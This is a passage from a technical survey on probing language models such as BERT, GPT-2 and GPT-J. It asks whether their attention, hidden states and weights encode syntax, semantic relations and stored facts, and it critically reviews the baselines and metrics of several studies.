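The results for determiners and direct objects are impressive, given that BERT never saw grammatical annotation in training. For adjectives and adverbs, the best attention head is only a little better than guessing by distance, and for nouns that modify other nouns it is essentially no better (70.4% against 70.2%). Each attention-head score is the best of 144 or 384, which inflates it somewhat. But the best heads in the model with random weights, chosen from the same number, stayed below 17% on all six relations, so selection can't explain much of BERT's accuracy.

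When Clark and colleagues scored all relations together, the best attention head reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word in the sentence. Htut and colleagues extracted complete trees from single attention heads. They used an algorithm that connects all the words of a sentence through the links with the largest total weight, and they supplied the root word. The trees were mostly better than a chain of neighbouring words, but not by much.

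Some of the disagreement with the annotation is a matter of convention. In "Dylan's songs", for example, annotators attach "Dylan" to "songs", whereas one attention head links "'s" to "songs". Clark and colleagues count this link as correct, which gives the head a score of 80.5% on possessives.

Better models also don't necessarily have attention heads that match syntactic relations more closely. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more data, and it does better on a wide range of language tasks. Yet in Htut and colleagues' test, its best attention head identified only 69.3% of direct objects and 74.4% of determiners. If results differ this much between two models with the same architecture, the results for BERT are a poor guide to the attention heads of current models.

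These findings are not very encouraging for MaMa. The best attention heads in BERT Base are all in layers 4 to 9 of 12, while MaMa averages over the last layer. BERT Large has 16 heads per layer, so a specialized head that puts a weight of 0.8 on the right verb would add only 0.05 to such an average.

The 86.8% accuracy for direct objects means that if a word is a direct object, the attention head usually points to its verb. A program that reads relations off a matrix relies on the converse, that a large weight usually indicates a relation. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a head could score 100% on direct objects and still give equally large weights to thousands of pairs that have no such link.

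### Coreference and combinations of attention heads

Clark and colleagues applied the same test to coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Dylan" and a later "he". They checked whether the main word of the later expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. The best attention head was right 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier expression was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word 52%, and using a small set of hand-written rules 69%. A neural system trained for the task had scored 83%, although under somewhat different conditions.

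This is one of the more useful results for reading facts, because texts often state a fact about "he" or "the singer" instead of repeating the name. MaMa used a separate program to resolve pronouns, but BERT's attention apparently already contains some of the information needed to do so.

Since different attention heads specialise in different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a probe to combine them. It estimates the probability that word i is the governor of word j as

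p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the weight from word i to word j in attention head k, and wₖ and uₖ are learned numbers that determine how much each attention head counts in each direction. With 144 attention heads, the probe has just 288 parameters. In a second version, these numbers depend on the two words, which the probe sees as GloVe embeddings. It can then rely on the determiner specialist when one of the words is "the".

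| Input to the probe | Correct governors (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the next word) | 26 |
| GloVe and attention from a BERT with random layers | 30 |
| GloVe and the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| GloVe and BERT's attention | 77 |

Together, the attention matrices contain far more grammatical information than any single one. However, a small network given only the two words and the distance between them gets 58% without BERT, so a good part of the 77% may not come from attention. The 19-point gap is a fairer estimate of what attention adds.

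### The previous-word pattern in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Instead of taking the most attended word, they calculated how much of an attention head's total weight falls on pairs of tokens with a grammatical link:

alignment = Σ αᵢⱼ dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of tokens in all sentences, and dep(i, j) is 1 if spaCy's grammatical analysis links the two tokens and 0 otherwise. Alignment was highest in the middle layers.

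The attention head with the highest alignment, 0.42, has little to do with grammar. It attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. Neighbouring tokens in these sentences are grammatically linked 42% of the time, so always attending to the previous token would get the same score. Vig and Belinkov noticed this because they also measured how much each head's attention weights vary between sentences. This head scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

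In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched BERT for attention heads that link verbs to their subjects or pronouns to nouns. The candidates they found mostly attend to the previous or next token. They concluded that in English it is hard to tell whether such a head tracks the grammatical relation or only the neighboring position, and suggested studying languages with freer word order.

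Vig and Belinkov found patterns closer to factual knowledge in GPT-2's last layers. In one attention head, a comma attends strongly to the place name before it, as in "Amman, Jordan" or "Marietta, Georgia". They think this helps the model predict the country or state that follows. If so, the model is using the fact that Amman is in Jordan, which doesn't appear in the attention matrix. Reading the large weight as a relation would only link the city to a comma.

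### Why so much attention goes to uninformative tokens

BERT's input has a special token at the start and a separator token after each piece of text. Clark and colleagues ran BERT Base on passages of up to 128 tokens with two separators each. In layers 6 to 10, the separators together received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues propose that attention goes to the separator when an attention head's function doesn't apply to a token, since the token's attention weights must still sum to one. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If separators instead collected information about the whole passage for other tokens to use, they should attend broadly to the text, but over 90% of their attention goes to themselves and each other.

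To test this idea, they computed how strongly BERT's prediction error responds to small changes in each attention weight. For the separator, the response becomes very small from layer 5 on, where attention to it also becomes high. A large weight on the separator therefore seems to make little difference to the output. This fits the explanation well, but we can't infer from small changes what would happen if the weight went to zero.

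GPT-2 similarly focuses much of its attention on the first token of a sentence. Vig and Belinkov found that this token receives 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis.

Studies that look for relations usually discard the special tokens, which is sensible but can make a weak preference look strong. If a word puts 0.95 of its attention on the separator and 0.02 on a verb, the verb can still be its most attended word once the separator is gone. Clark and colleagues report that ignoring the special tokens made little difference to the accuracy of most attention heads, so the heads usually do respond to the grammatical relation where it is present. Weak preferences are more likely to mislead for pairs of words with no relation, which their test leaves out.

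In GPT-2, the first token is often an ordinary word, and sometimes the subject of the triple. In "Dylan is a songwriter", a large weight from "is" to "Dylan" could be null attention, because "Dylan" comes first. MaMa's scores for GPT-2 may include some of this, unless the program puts another token in front of the sentence. Punctuation could cause a related error in BERT. Clark and colleagues found that attention heads in the deepest layers often attend heavily to commas and full stops, and MaMa once returned a comma as a relation.

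Kovaleva and colleagues estimated what share of BERT's attention matrices could reflect the structure of the text. They sorted about 400 matrices by hand into five visual patterns and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Vertical stripes come almost entirely from attention to special tokens, and diagonals from attention to neighbouring tokens. The share of matrices without any such regular pattern, which they describe as an upper bound, ranged from 32% to 61% depending on the task.

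### Parse trees in the geometry of hidden states

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for grammar in hidden states instead of attention. Their probe tests whether the distance between two words' hidden states can reflect the number of links on the path between those words in the parse tree.

Hidden states also contain much besides grammar, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which keeps only some directions. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of words i and j, then

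squared distance = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In "Dylan is a songwriter", the usual annotation makes "Dylan", "is" and "a" depend on "songwriter", so each is one link from "songwriter" and two links from the other two. Suppose B maps "songwriter" to (0, 0, 0), "Dylan" to (1, 0, 0), "is" to (0, 1, 0) and "a" to (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "songwriter" to any of the other words is then 1, and the squared distance between any two of those words is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the tree. The same construction works for any tree if every link gets its own dimension.

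Ordinary distances would not work. "Songwriter" would have to lie halfway between "Dylan" and "is", and also halfway between "Dylan" and "a". This would put "is" and "a" in the same place, although they should be two apart. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, also reports that squared distances work considerably better in practice.

To train the probe, Hewitt and Manning adjusted only the matrix B and left BERT unchanged. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection with hand-made parse trees. For every pair of words in a sentence, training reduces the gap between their squared distance and the number of links between them in the parse tree. To get a tree for a new sentence, the probe computes all pairwise distances and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all words with the smallest total distance. These links have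 no direction, so a second matrix estimates how deep each word lies in the tree, and the deeper word in each link is the dependent.

The standard score is the share of annotated links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction. Clark and colleagues quote a score of 80% for this probe on BERT. Hewitt and Manning found such trees in BERT and in ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer, but not in their baselines. One baseline was ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. B can't produce good trees from just any vectors, so the hidden states must contribute a good deal.

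How much they contribute is harder to say, because the score also depends on the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the probe with a more conventional parser that had equally few parameters. On the same measure, the parser scored higher in seven of nine languages, and by 11.1 points in English. BERT's hidden states therefore probably contain more syntactic information than the 80% suggests. This also weakens the argument of Clark and colleagues, who concluded from the similarity between 80% and their own 77% that hidden states contain little syntactic information beyond what is in the attention matrices.

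A more basic limitation for reading facts is that the probe indicates which words are connected but not how, so the most it could recover from the example is that "Dylan" and "songwriter" are somehow connected.

### From grammar to semantic relations

Kovaleva and colleagues tested semantic links using FrameNet, a database that describes situations and the roles in them. The verb "sell", for example, evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. They selected 473 short sentences in which the word that evokes the situation and the word that fills a role are at least two tokens apart, which excludes attention heads that only attend to the next word. For each head in BERT Base, they recorded the largest attention weight between the linked words and averaged it over all sentences.

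Two of the 144 attention heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both link "agitated" to "he". Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and it may be weaker still. They note that both averages lie above the 99th percentile for all attention heads. But if that percentile refers to the 144 averages, one or two heads will always lie above it, even in a model with random weights. They also don't report the weights between words with no such link.

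*Attention Understands Semantic Relations*, by Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2022), covers many more relations, taken from Wikidata. A candidate triple is a subject, a relation word and an object that all appear in the same sentence, such as "Russia", "capital" and "Moscow". The three words form six ordered pairs, and each pair has one weight in each of BERT Base's 144 attention heads, so each candidate is represented by 6 × 144 = 864 numbers. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, uses these numbers to classify the candidate as a genuine triple or not. A second classifier assigns it one of 95 Wikidata relations.

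According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an earlier probe for grammar similarly collected the weights between two words from all attention heads. It scored 85.8% on a two-way classification of dependency relations and 71.9% on the harder task of telling several types apart.

Chizhikova and colleagues' first classifier was 90.2% accurate on equal numbers of true and false triples, and their second reached an F1 of 0.863. When the weights came from a BERT with random parameters, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 49.8%, which is close to guessing, and the second's F1 fell to 0.018. Training clearly put information about these relations into the attention weights.

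On ordinary text, the whole system did much worse. In a test of different confidence thresholds, its F1 was at most 0.176. When Chizhikova and colleagues ranked the candidates by the first classifier's confidence, the F1 was 0.312 on T-REx, the dataset that had also supplied the training examples, and 0.208 on DocRED, another dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The results depend heavily on the length of the sentence:

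| Tokens in the sentence | Candidates on average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 10 to 20 | 118 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20 to 40 | 841 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 40 to 70 | 4,169 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

A candidate combines three phrases, so the number of candidates grows roughly with the cube of the length, while the number of true triples hardly changes. Suppose 3 of 841 candidates are true and the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the others. It then returns about 84 false triples, and its precision is below 4% even if it finds all three true ones. This is a practical consequence of the converse problem described above for direct objects, that a pattern typical of true relations can also be common among the far more numerous false ones.

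The classifiers did better with the attention weights between the relation word and the object than with those between the subject and the object. Chizhikova and colleagues explain that if both entities are people, only the relation word can distinguish a father from a spouse. This suggests that the classifiers partly recognise words like "capital" from the way other words attend to them. Hidden states, which represent words more directly, gave over 99% on picking the relation. A classifier that saw only the relation word would have been a useful comparison, since it might also score well without using any information BERT stores about entities such as Russia.

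They found no attention head that specialises in a single Wikidata relation. The information was spread over many heads and all layers, and they suggest that MaMa would benefit from using more than the last layer. In MaMa's own tuning experiments, the average of all layers did worse than the last one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a trained classifier can learn which heads are informative, whereas an average weights them all equally.

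Some of the second classifier's errors reflect similarity in meaning. For example, it often confuses writers, composers and screenwriters. When Chizhikova and colleagues grouped relations by the attention weights that mattered for them, the groups made sense, with places and dates of birth and death close together. Merging relations that were similar by this measure improved F1, while merging them by Wikidata's hierarchy lowered it. The researchers leave open whether the grouping reflects the types of entities involved or the sentence constructions that typically express a relation.

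### Attention matrices as input to a trained extractor

If attention matrices contain useful links between words, adding those links to an extraction system should improve it. Yang, Ji and Wu (2022), in *Explore Unsupervised Structures in PLMs for Relation Extraction*, tested this on a system that already used BERT's hidden states. They added a network that updates each word's vector using the vectors of the words linked to it, and took the links from seven kinds of matrix derived from BERT.

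Three of these come from attention, and three use gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction of one word is to another. The remaining one, perturbed masking, hides word i and records the hidden state at its position, then hides word j as well and measures how far that hidden state moves. This avoids the problem with separators, because hiding a word that receives a large attention weight but contributes nothing does not move the hidden state.

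On three datasets of news, scientific and crowdsourced text, 20 of the 21 combinations improved on the system without added links. The largest gains were 1.60 F1 points on news, 0.84 on scientific text and 0.41 on crowdsourced text. The matrices also did better than a conventional parser's trees in 20 of 21 cases. On scientific text, the parser's trees lowered the score by 0.49 points, perhaps because the parser was not trained on such text.

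But the added network also makes the system larger. To account for this, Yang and colleagues ran the network with trivial links, in which each word connects only to itself or only to the next word. Five of the six trivial versions improved on the original system, and only 12 of the 21 BERT matrices beat both kinds of trivial link. On news, the best attention matrix was 0.46 points ahead of the better trivial version, so about 70% of its 1.60-point gain could be achieved without any information from BERT's attention. The comparison also slightly favors attention, because only BERT offers a choice of 12 layers.

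A small advantage remains, which suggests that attention matrices contain some links between entities that the extractor did not get from the hidden states alone. As with MaMa, though, the sentences already state the relations, so this isn't evidence of stored facts.

### Present but not necessarily used

All these comparisons correlate a model's internal numbers with labels that people or programs assigned to the text. Clark and colleagues are explicit about this, and acknowledge earlier work in which large changes to attention weights often left a model's predictions the same. They reply that they want to know what BERT has learned, and they consider it an important finding that an attention head has learned a grammatical relation, even if BERT doesn't always use that head for a given task.

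A readout of facts often has to support the stronger claim that the model uses the extracted information. Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether BERT needs the two attention heads that matched FrameNet. After training BERT further on seven language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, they replaced the attention weights in each of these two heads with equal weights for all tokens. Neither replacement lowered accuracy on any task. They conclude that BERT doesn't rely on the information in these heads for these tasks. However, other heads may supply the same information, and recognising paraphrases may not require it.

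The match for direct objects is much stronger, with one BERT attention head finding the right verb 87% of the time. However, Clark and colleagues did not switch this head off, and BERT might predict missing words just as well without it.

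## Entity links and facts read from embeddings, hidden states and weights

Attention matrices only link words in the input. Embeddings, hidden states and weights are not limited in this way, so researchers have tried to read links between concepts, and in some cases the missing part of a fact, directly from them.

### A tree of concepts from pairs of hidden states

WordNet, a hand-built database of about 117,000 concepts, records which concepts are subclasses of others (a poodle is a dog, and a dog is an animal). In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) trained a probe to recover this hierarchy from nine models. Word2Vec and GloVe store one fixed vector per word, GPT-2 and T5 generate text, and the other five (ELMo, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) are mainly used to represent words in context.

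For the models that use context, the researchers took sentences from WordNet's definitions, ran each model on them, and joined a word's hidden states from all layers into one vector, which has 25,600 numbers for BERT Large. A small neural network takes the vectors of two concepts and estimates the probability that the first lies above the second in the hierarchy, either directly or several levels up.

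Each training example combines a concept, one of its ancestors and an unrelated third concept. The three concepts form six ordered pairs, only one of which is correct, so the network has to learn the direction of the link too. No concept appears in both training and test data. When the researchers replaced the models' vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

The probabilities don't necessarily form a tree. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to (animal, dog), 0.9 to (dog, poodle) and 0.8 to (animal, poodle), and zero to the reversed pairs (the numbers are invented). All three links are correct, but in a tree "poodle" can have only one parent. One solution is to use 1 minus the probability as a distance, which gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. An algorithm then finds the tree with the smallest total distance in which every concept except the root has exactly one parent,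 which puts "poodle" under "dog". This tree is the directed counterpart of the spanning tree in Hewitt and Manning's probe.

The alternative is to count shared relatives, because a concept and its direct parent have most of their ancestors and descendants in common:

d(u, v) = −p(u, v) Σⱼ [p(u, j) p(v, j) + p(j, u) p(j, v)]

Here p(u, v) is the probability that u lies above v, and j runs over all other concepts. In the example, "dog" and "poodle" share the ancestor "animal", so their distance is −0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.65. "Animal" and "dog" share the descendant "poodle", and their distance is also −0.65. "Animal" and "poodle" have a distance of 0 because "dog" lies below one and above the other, so they share no ancestor or descendant. The gap between the direct links and the indirect one is therefore wider than with the simpler distance.

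Comparing all of the roughly 82,000 nouns in WordNet would mean about 6.7 billion ordered pairs, so Aspillaga and colleagues only reconstructed a tree of 46 concepts that the probe had not seen. They measured its tree edit distance from the original, the number of single-node changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The table gives the average for the two distance measures, next to the probe's F1 on pairs and on three kinds of concept. All figures are for the larger version of each model.

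| Model | F1 on pairs | Tree edit distance | F1, artifacts | F1, social groups | F1, taxonomic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.77 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GloVe | 0.79 | 58 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| T5 | 0.81 | 56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ELMo | 0.83 | 53 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 49 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 55 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
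| XLNet | 0.82 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| ALBERT | 0.82 | 51 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The differences on pairs are small, especially since always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data. BERT produced the best tree, but 49 changes is a lot for 46 concepts. Without the distance for a random tree, it's hard to say how much better this is than guessing. In the tree reconstructed from BERT Large, the main categories are recognisable, but the finer links are often wrong.

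Good pairwise scores don't guarantee a good tree. ELMo has the highest F1 on pairs but the fourth-best tree. Aspillaga and colleagues point out that one wrong link can displace everything connected to it, and that unrelated pairs are much more common in a real graph than in their balanced test. A tree of 46 concepts has 2,070 ordered pairs but only 45 links.

The errors differ by type of model. Word2Vec and GloVe do worst on artifacts and social groups. They also do worse on words with several senses, but multiple senses hardly affect the other models. Nearly all models do worse on more specific concepts. Very frequent concepts also cause problems, mostly for Word2Vec, GloVe and the text generators.

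On taxonomic groups, such as biological families and genera, the ranking of the models is almost reversed. Aspillaga and colleagues looked at the sentences and suspect that context misleads the models, because one genus name could often be replaced with another and the sentence would still make sense. This fits the good scores of Word2Vec and GloVe, which don't use context, but it doesn't explain why T5 also scores well, since T5 uses context. They also describe the category as difficult for all models, although Word2Vec's score of 0.69 is barely below its score for artifacts.

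Some of the probe's success could come from the sentences, since a definition usually mentions a more general concept. The researchers also tried a linear probe like Hewitt and Manning's, but it could not recover WordNet's structure. They conclude that the models don't represent this hierarchy linearly, and suggest that the models may learn it as a by-product of predicting words and not rely on it.

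### Clouds of hidden states

The probe learned the "is above" relation from WordNet, but Bricman, in *Nested State Clouds*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, tried to get a hierarchy from BERT without labelled examples. The word "fruit" can refer to an apple, a banana or many other things, so its hidden states should vary more than those of "apple". If each word's hidden states are treated as a cloud of points, the cloud for "fruit" should enclose the one for "apple".

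Bricman chose 100 concepts by hand and collected every passage that mentions them in a corpus of 11,038 books, which was part of BERT's training text. He took the hidden states from BERT's last layer and dropped any concept with fewer than 768 occurrences, the number of dimensions in a hidden state. He then summarised each cloud in a matrix called a conceptor,

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where R is the correlation matrix of the hidden states, I is the identity matrix and α is a setting. If the cloud has a spread of r in some direction, the conceptor has the value r/(r + α⁻²) there, which lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a spread of 4 becomes 0.8 and a spread of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

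In the original theory of conceptors, concept 1 is more abstract than concept 2 if all eigenvalues of C₁ − C₂ are positive. Roughly, this means the first cloud extends further in every direction. With real data in 768 dimensions, this practically never happens. Even for "vegetable" and "carrot", many eigenvalues are negative. Bricman therefore used the mean of the eigenvalues, which is positive for this pair.

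Unfortunately, the mean no longer measures nesting. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of a difference is the difference of the traces. Bricman's measure therefore equals

(trace C₁ − trace C₂)/768

which compares the overall spread of the two clouds regardless of direction. Take two dimensions, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the first conceptor and 0.1 and 0.8 in the second. The eigenvalues of the difference are 0.8 and −0.7, and their mean is 0.05. The first concept counts as more abstract, although neither cloud encloses the other. Similarly, "fruit" will come out as more or less abstract than "galaxy", although Bricman gives these as an example of two concepts with no such relation.

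Bricman built the graph with simulated annealing. The search starts without links and adds or removes one at random in each step. It sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, but less often as it proceeds. The score rewards links from more abstract to less abstract concepts. It penalises a large number of links and any departure from a target of three children and one parent per concept.

Since the comparison only depends on each concept's total spread, which we can call tᵢ, the reward for abstraction simplifies to a sum over concepts:

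Σ tᵢ × (number of children of i − number of parents of i)

up to a constant factor. The penalties also depend only on the numbers of children and parents. So the score would be the same if "carrot" were under "vegetable" and "orange juice" under "juice", or the other way round. As described in the thesis, then, the method can rank concepts by generality, but nothing in the score determines which specific concept belongs under which general one. Bricman reports that the search is robust to its starting point when there are few concepts. That is surprising if many graphs tie for the best score, unless it refers to the score instead of the links.

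He judged the results by looking at them. One graph correctly had "apple" under "fruit" and "orange juice" under "juice". In another, every link was valid, but "carrot" and "potato" were directly under "food" instead of "vegetable". When most of the concepts are foods, a ranking by generality alone might produce many such links. Showing that the clouds contribute more than this would require a mixed set of concepts and a comparison with randomly chosen links.

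Bricman acknowledges that the settings are brittle and that sensible results are hard to get beyond a handful of concepts. He also found that the cloud for "plant" contains at least three clusters, corresponding to vegetation, the act of planting and factories, so an ambiguous word can look abstract because its meanings are far apart. Separating the senses with a standard clustering method made the graphs worse.

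### Relations as linear maps

A hierarchy of concepts doesn't include facts such as Dylan's occupation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) chose a relation and tried to read the object from the subject's hidden state. They mainly used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that, like GPT-2, processes text from left to right.

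Take the prompt "Dylan works as a". Let s be the hidden state of "Dylan" in one of the lower or middle layers, and o the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the next word. The layers in between compute o from s by a complicated function F. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a much simpler formula gives the same answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

W is the Jacobian of F, computed from the model itself. Each entry is the rate at which one component of o changes when one component of s changes slightly. The vector b = F(s) − Ws makes the formula exact for the subject at which the Jacobian was computed.

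For a two-dimensional example, again with invented numbers, suppose that F(s₁, s₂) = (s₁², s₁ + s₂), and that the model outputs "songwriter" if the first component of F(s) is larger and "painter" if the second is. For Dylan, s = (2, 1) and F(s) = (4, 3), so the model outputs "songwriter". The Jacobian W at this point has the rows (4, 0) and (1, 1), so Ws = (8, 3) and b = (4, 3) − (8, 3) = (−4, 0).

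We can now apply W and b to other people:

| Subject | s | Full model | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | (2, 1) | (4, 3), songwriter | (4, 3), songwriter |
| Picasso | (1, 2) | (1, 3), painter | (0, 3), painter |
| Cohen | (4, 9) | (16, 13), songwriter | (12, 13), painter |

The formula gives the right answer for Picasso even though the numbers are slightly inaccurate. It fails for Cohen, whose hidden state is further from the one where we computed the Jacobian.

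Hernandez and colleagues average W and b over eight examples of the relation. They also multiply W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much o changes between subjects. They don't train a probe, but they choose the layer separately for each relation.

The first of their two scores, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same word. They only count facts that the model gets right, which for GPT-J was about half of the 9,696 factual examples. Faithfulness was above 60% in 48% of the relations. This is 22 of the 46 relations with a score for GPT-J (they had collected 47), and the share varies a lot by category:

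| Category | Example | Relations with a score | Faithfulness above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Country and capital | 26 | 7 |
| Commonsense | Fruit and its colour | 8 | 5 |
| Linguistic | Verb and past tense | 6 | 4 |
| Bias | Occupation and typical gender | 6 | 6 |

The headline figure is too high for the kind of fact found in Wikidata, where about a quarter of the relations pass. The bias relations do best, but several have only two possible objects, which makes the right one easy to guess.

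Their second score, causality, measures whether they can use the formula to change the model's answer. To change the answer for Dylan to "painter" in the example, we subtract Dylan's output (4, 3) from Picasso's (1, 3) and multiply the difference by the inverse of W, which gives (−0.75, 0.75). Adding this to Dylan's hidden state gives (1.25, 1.75). From that state, the full model computes about (1.56, 3) and answers "painter". Hernandez and colleagues use an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions of W, because these would amplify noise.

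These are the results for some of the relations in GPT-J:

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person and occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person and father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

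GPT-J outputs the right CEO for dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of these answers. They suggest that there may be too many names for the model to represent linearly in a single layer. The number of objects can't be the only reason, since linear methods work very well for past tenses, which have 76 objects. But a past tense is also much easier to predict from the verb than a CEO's name is from the company.

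Causality is almost always higher than faithfulness, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.59. A successful edit therefore doesn't mean the formula describes the model's computation accurately. Pushing the hidden state in roughly the right direction can be enough to change the answer.

The experiments also show why embeddings are a poor source of most facts. The same method was much less faithful on the subject's embedding than on a later hidden state, evidently because the lower layers add a good deal of information about the subject. Faithfulness often drops again in the upper layers. For athletes and their sports, it was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fell steeply, perhaps because the model discards this information in favour of predicting the next word.

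This readout provides better evidence of stored facts than the attention search did. The formula works about as well on prompts that contain only the subject, so the object can't come from the text. Hernandez and colleagues also tested it on misleading prompts, which stated a falsehood such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the linear formula to the last mention of the subject returned the true answer 54% of the time and ranked it in the top three 71% of the time. The formula can therefore often recover a remembered fact that the text contradicts, whereas the DeepEx readout for Nicholas Liverpool matched the sentence rather than the model's memory.

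The evaluation checks only the first token of the object. Many university names begin with "University of", and the first token distinguishes only 54% of them, so the faithfulness of 0.64 for that relation is probably inflated. The evaluation also covers only 47 relations, none of which involve calculation or several steps of reasoning. Results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B were broadly similar to those for GPT-J, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71 between their scores per relation and GPT-J's.

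The results seem to conflict with the claim by Aspillaga and colleagues that semantic relations are not linear. In GPT-J, the relation between an object and its superclass has a faithfulness of 0.85. But this relation has only ten possible superclasses, and fitting a separate map for one relation is an easier test than finding a single geometry for all of WordNet. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examines why some relations are linear and others are not, which remains unclear.

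### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Unlike hidden states, a model's weights don't depend on the text it is processing, but they consist of millions of numbers without obvious meaning. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed translating the weights into words.

GPT-2 turns its last hidden state into word scores by multiplying it by the embedding table. Earlier work had done the same with hidden states from lower layers and with some vectors in the MLP layers. Dar and colleagues extended this to all the large matrices. An MLP vector becomes a list of words with scores, and an attention head becomes a table with a score for every pair of words.

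An attention head uses two such tables. One comes from the query and key matrices and indicates which words attract attention from which others. The other comes from the value matrix and the head's part of the output matrix, whose product we can call W_VO. It indicates which words the attention head makes more likely after attending to a given word. With the embeddings as the rows of E, the second table is

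M = E W_VO Eᵀ

In GPT-2, an attention head's token-by-token matrix has 50,257 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. But each head uses only 64 dimensions, so the entries are far from independent, and some large ones may be side effects of others.

The best evidence for this approach comes from using it to transfer knowledge between models. Dar and colleagues took a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used the vocabulary to translate its weights for a second model without that training. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. After GPT-2 had learned to classify film reviews, the changes in its weights also translated into words that express opinions about films.

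The method ignores biases and the normalisation steps between layers. In theory, it also requires a model that converts hidden states into word scores by a single multiplication. GPT-2 does this, but BERT puts a small non-linear network in between. In practice, Dar and colleagues could still use the vocabulary to match the layers of different BERT models.

### Attention heads that map countries to capitals

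A table with 2.5 billion entries is too large to read. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that looks up known pairs in it. They define the table as

M = E W_VO U

where U is the matrix that converts hidden states into word scores, which some models learn separately from the embeddings.

Here is a miniature version with two dimensions. Suppose that the embeddings of "France" and "Egypt" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that W_VO has the rows (0, 2) and (3, 0). Multiplying gives (0, 2) for France and (3, 0) for Egypt. If the columns of U for "Paris" and "Cairo" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the table looks like this:

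| | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | 3 |

This attention head promotes the capital of whichever country it attends to. The relation score is the share of known pairs for which the object is among the k highest entries in the subject's row. It's 100% here, even with k = 1. For real models, Elhelo and Geva mostly used k = 10, or k = 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with heads that had random weights.

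MAPS was applied to 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. Its scores were checked by running the models on short texts such as "This is a document about England" and recording which words each attention head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head could attend only to the subject, the correlation between the scores and the recorded results was 0.85 for countries and capitals and 0.76 for countries and languages, but only 0.46 for products and the companies that make them and 0.44 for work and its location.

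The linear formula of Hernandez and colleagues also has difficulty with products, with a faithfulness of 0.31 for this relation. MAPS may have difficulty partly because its table starts from embeddings and so misses what the lower layers add about a subject. This added information may matter less for country names than for product names.

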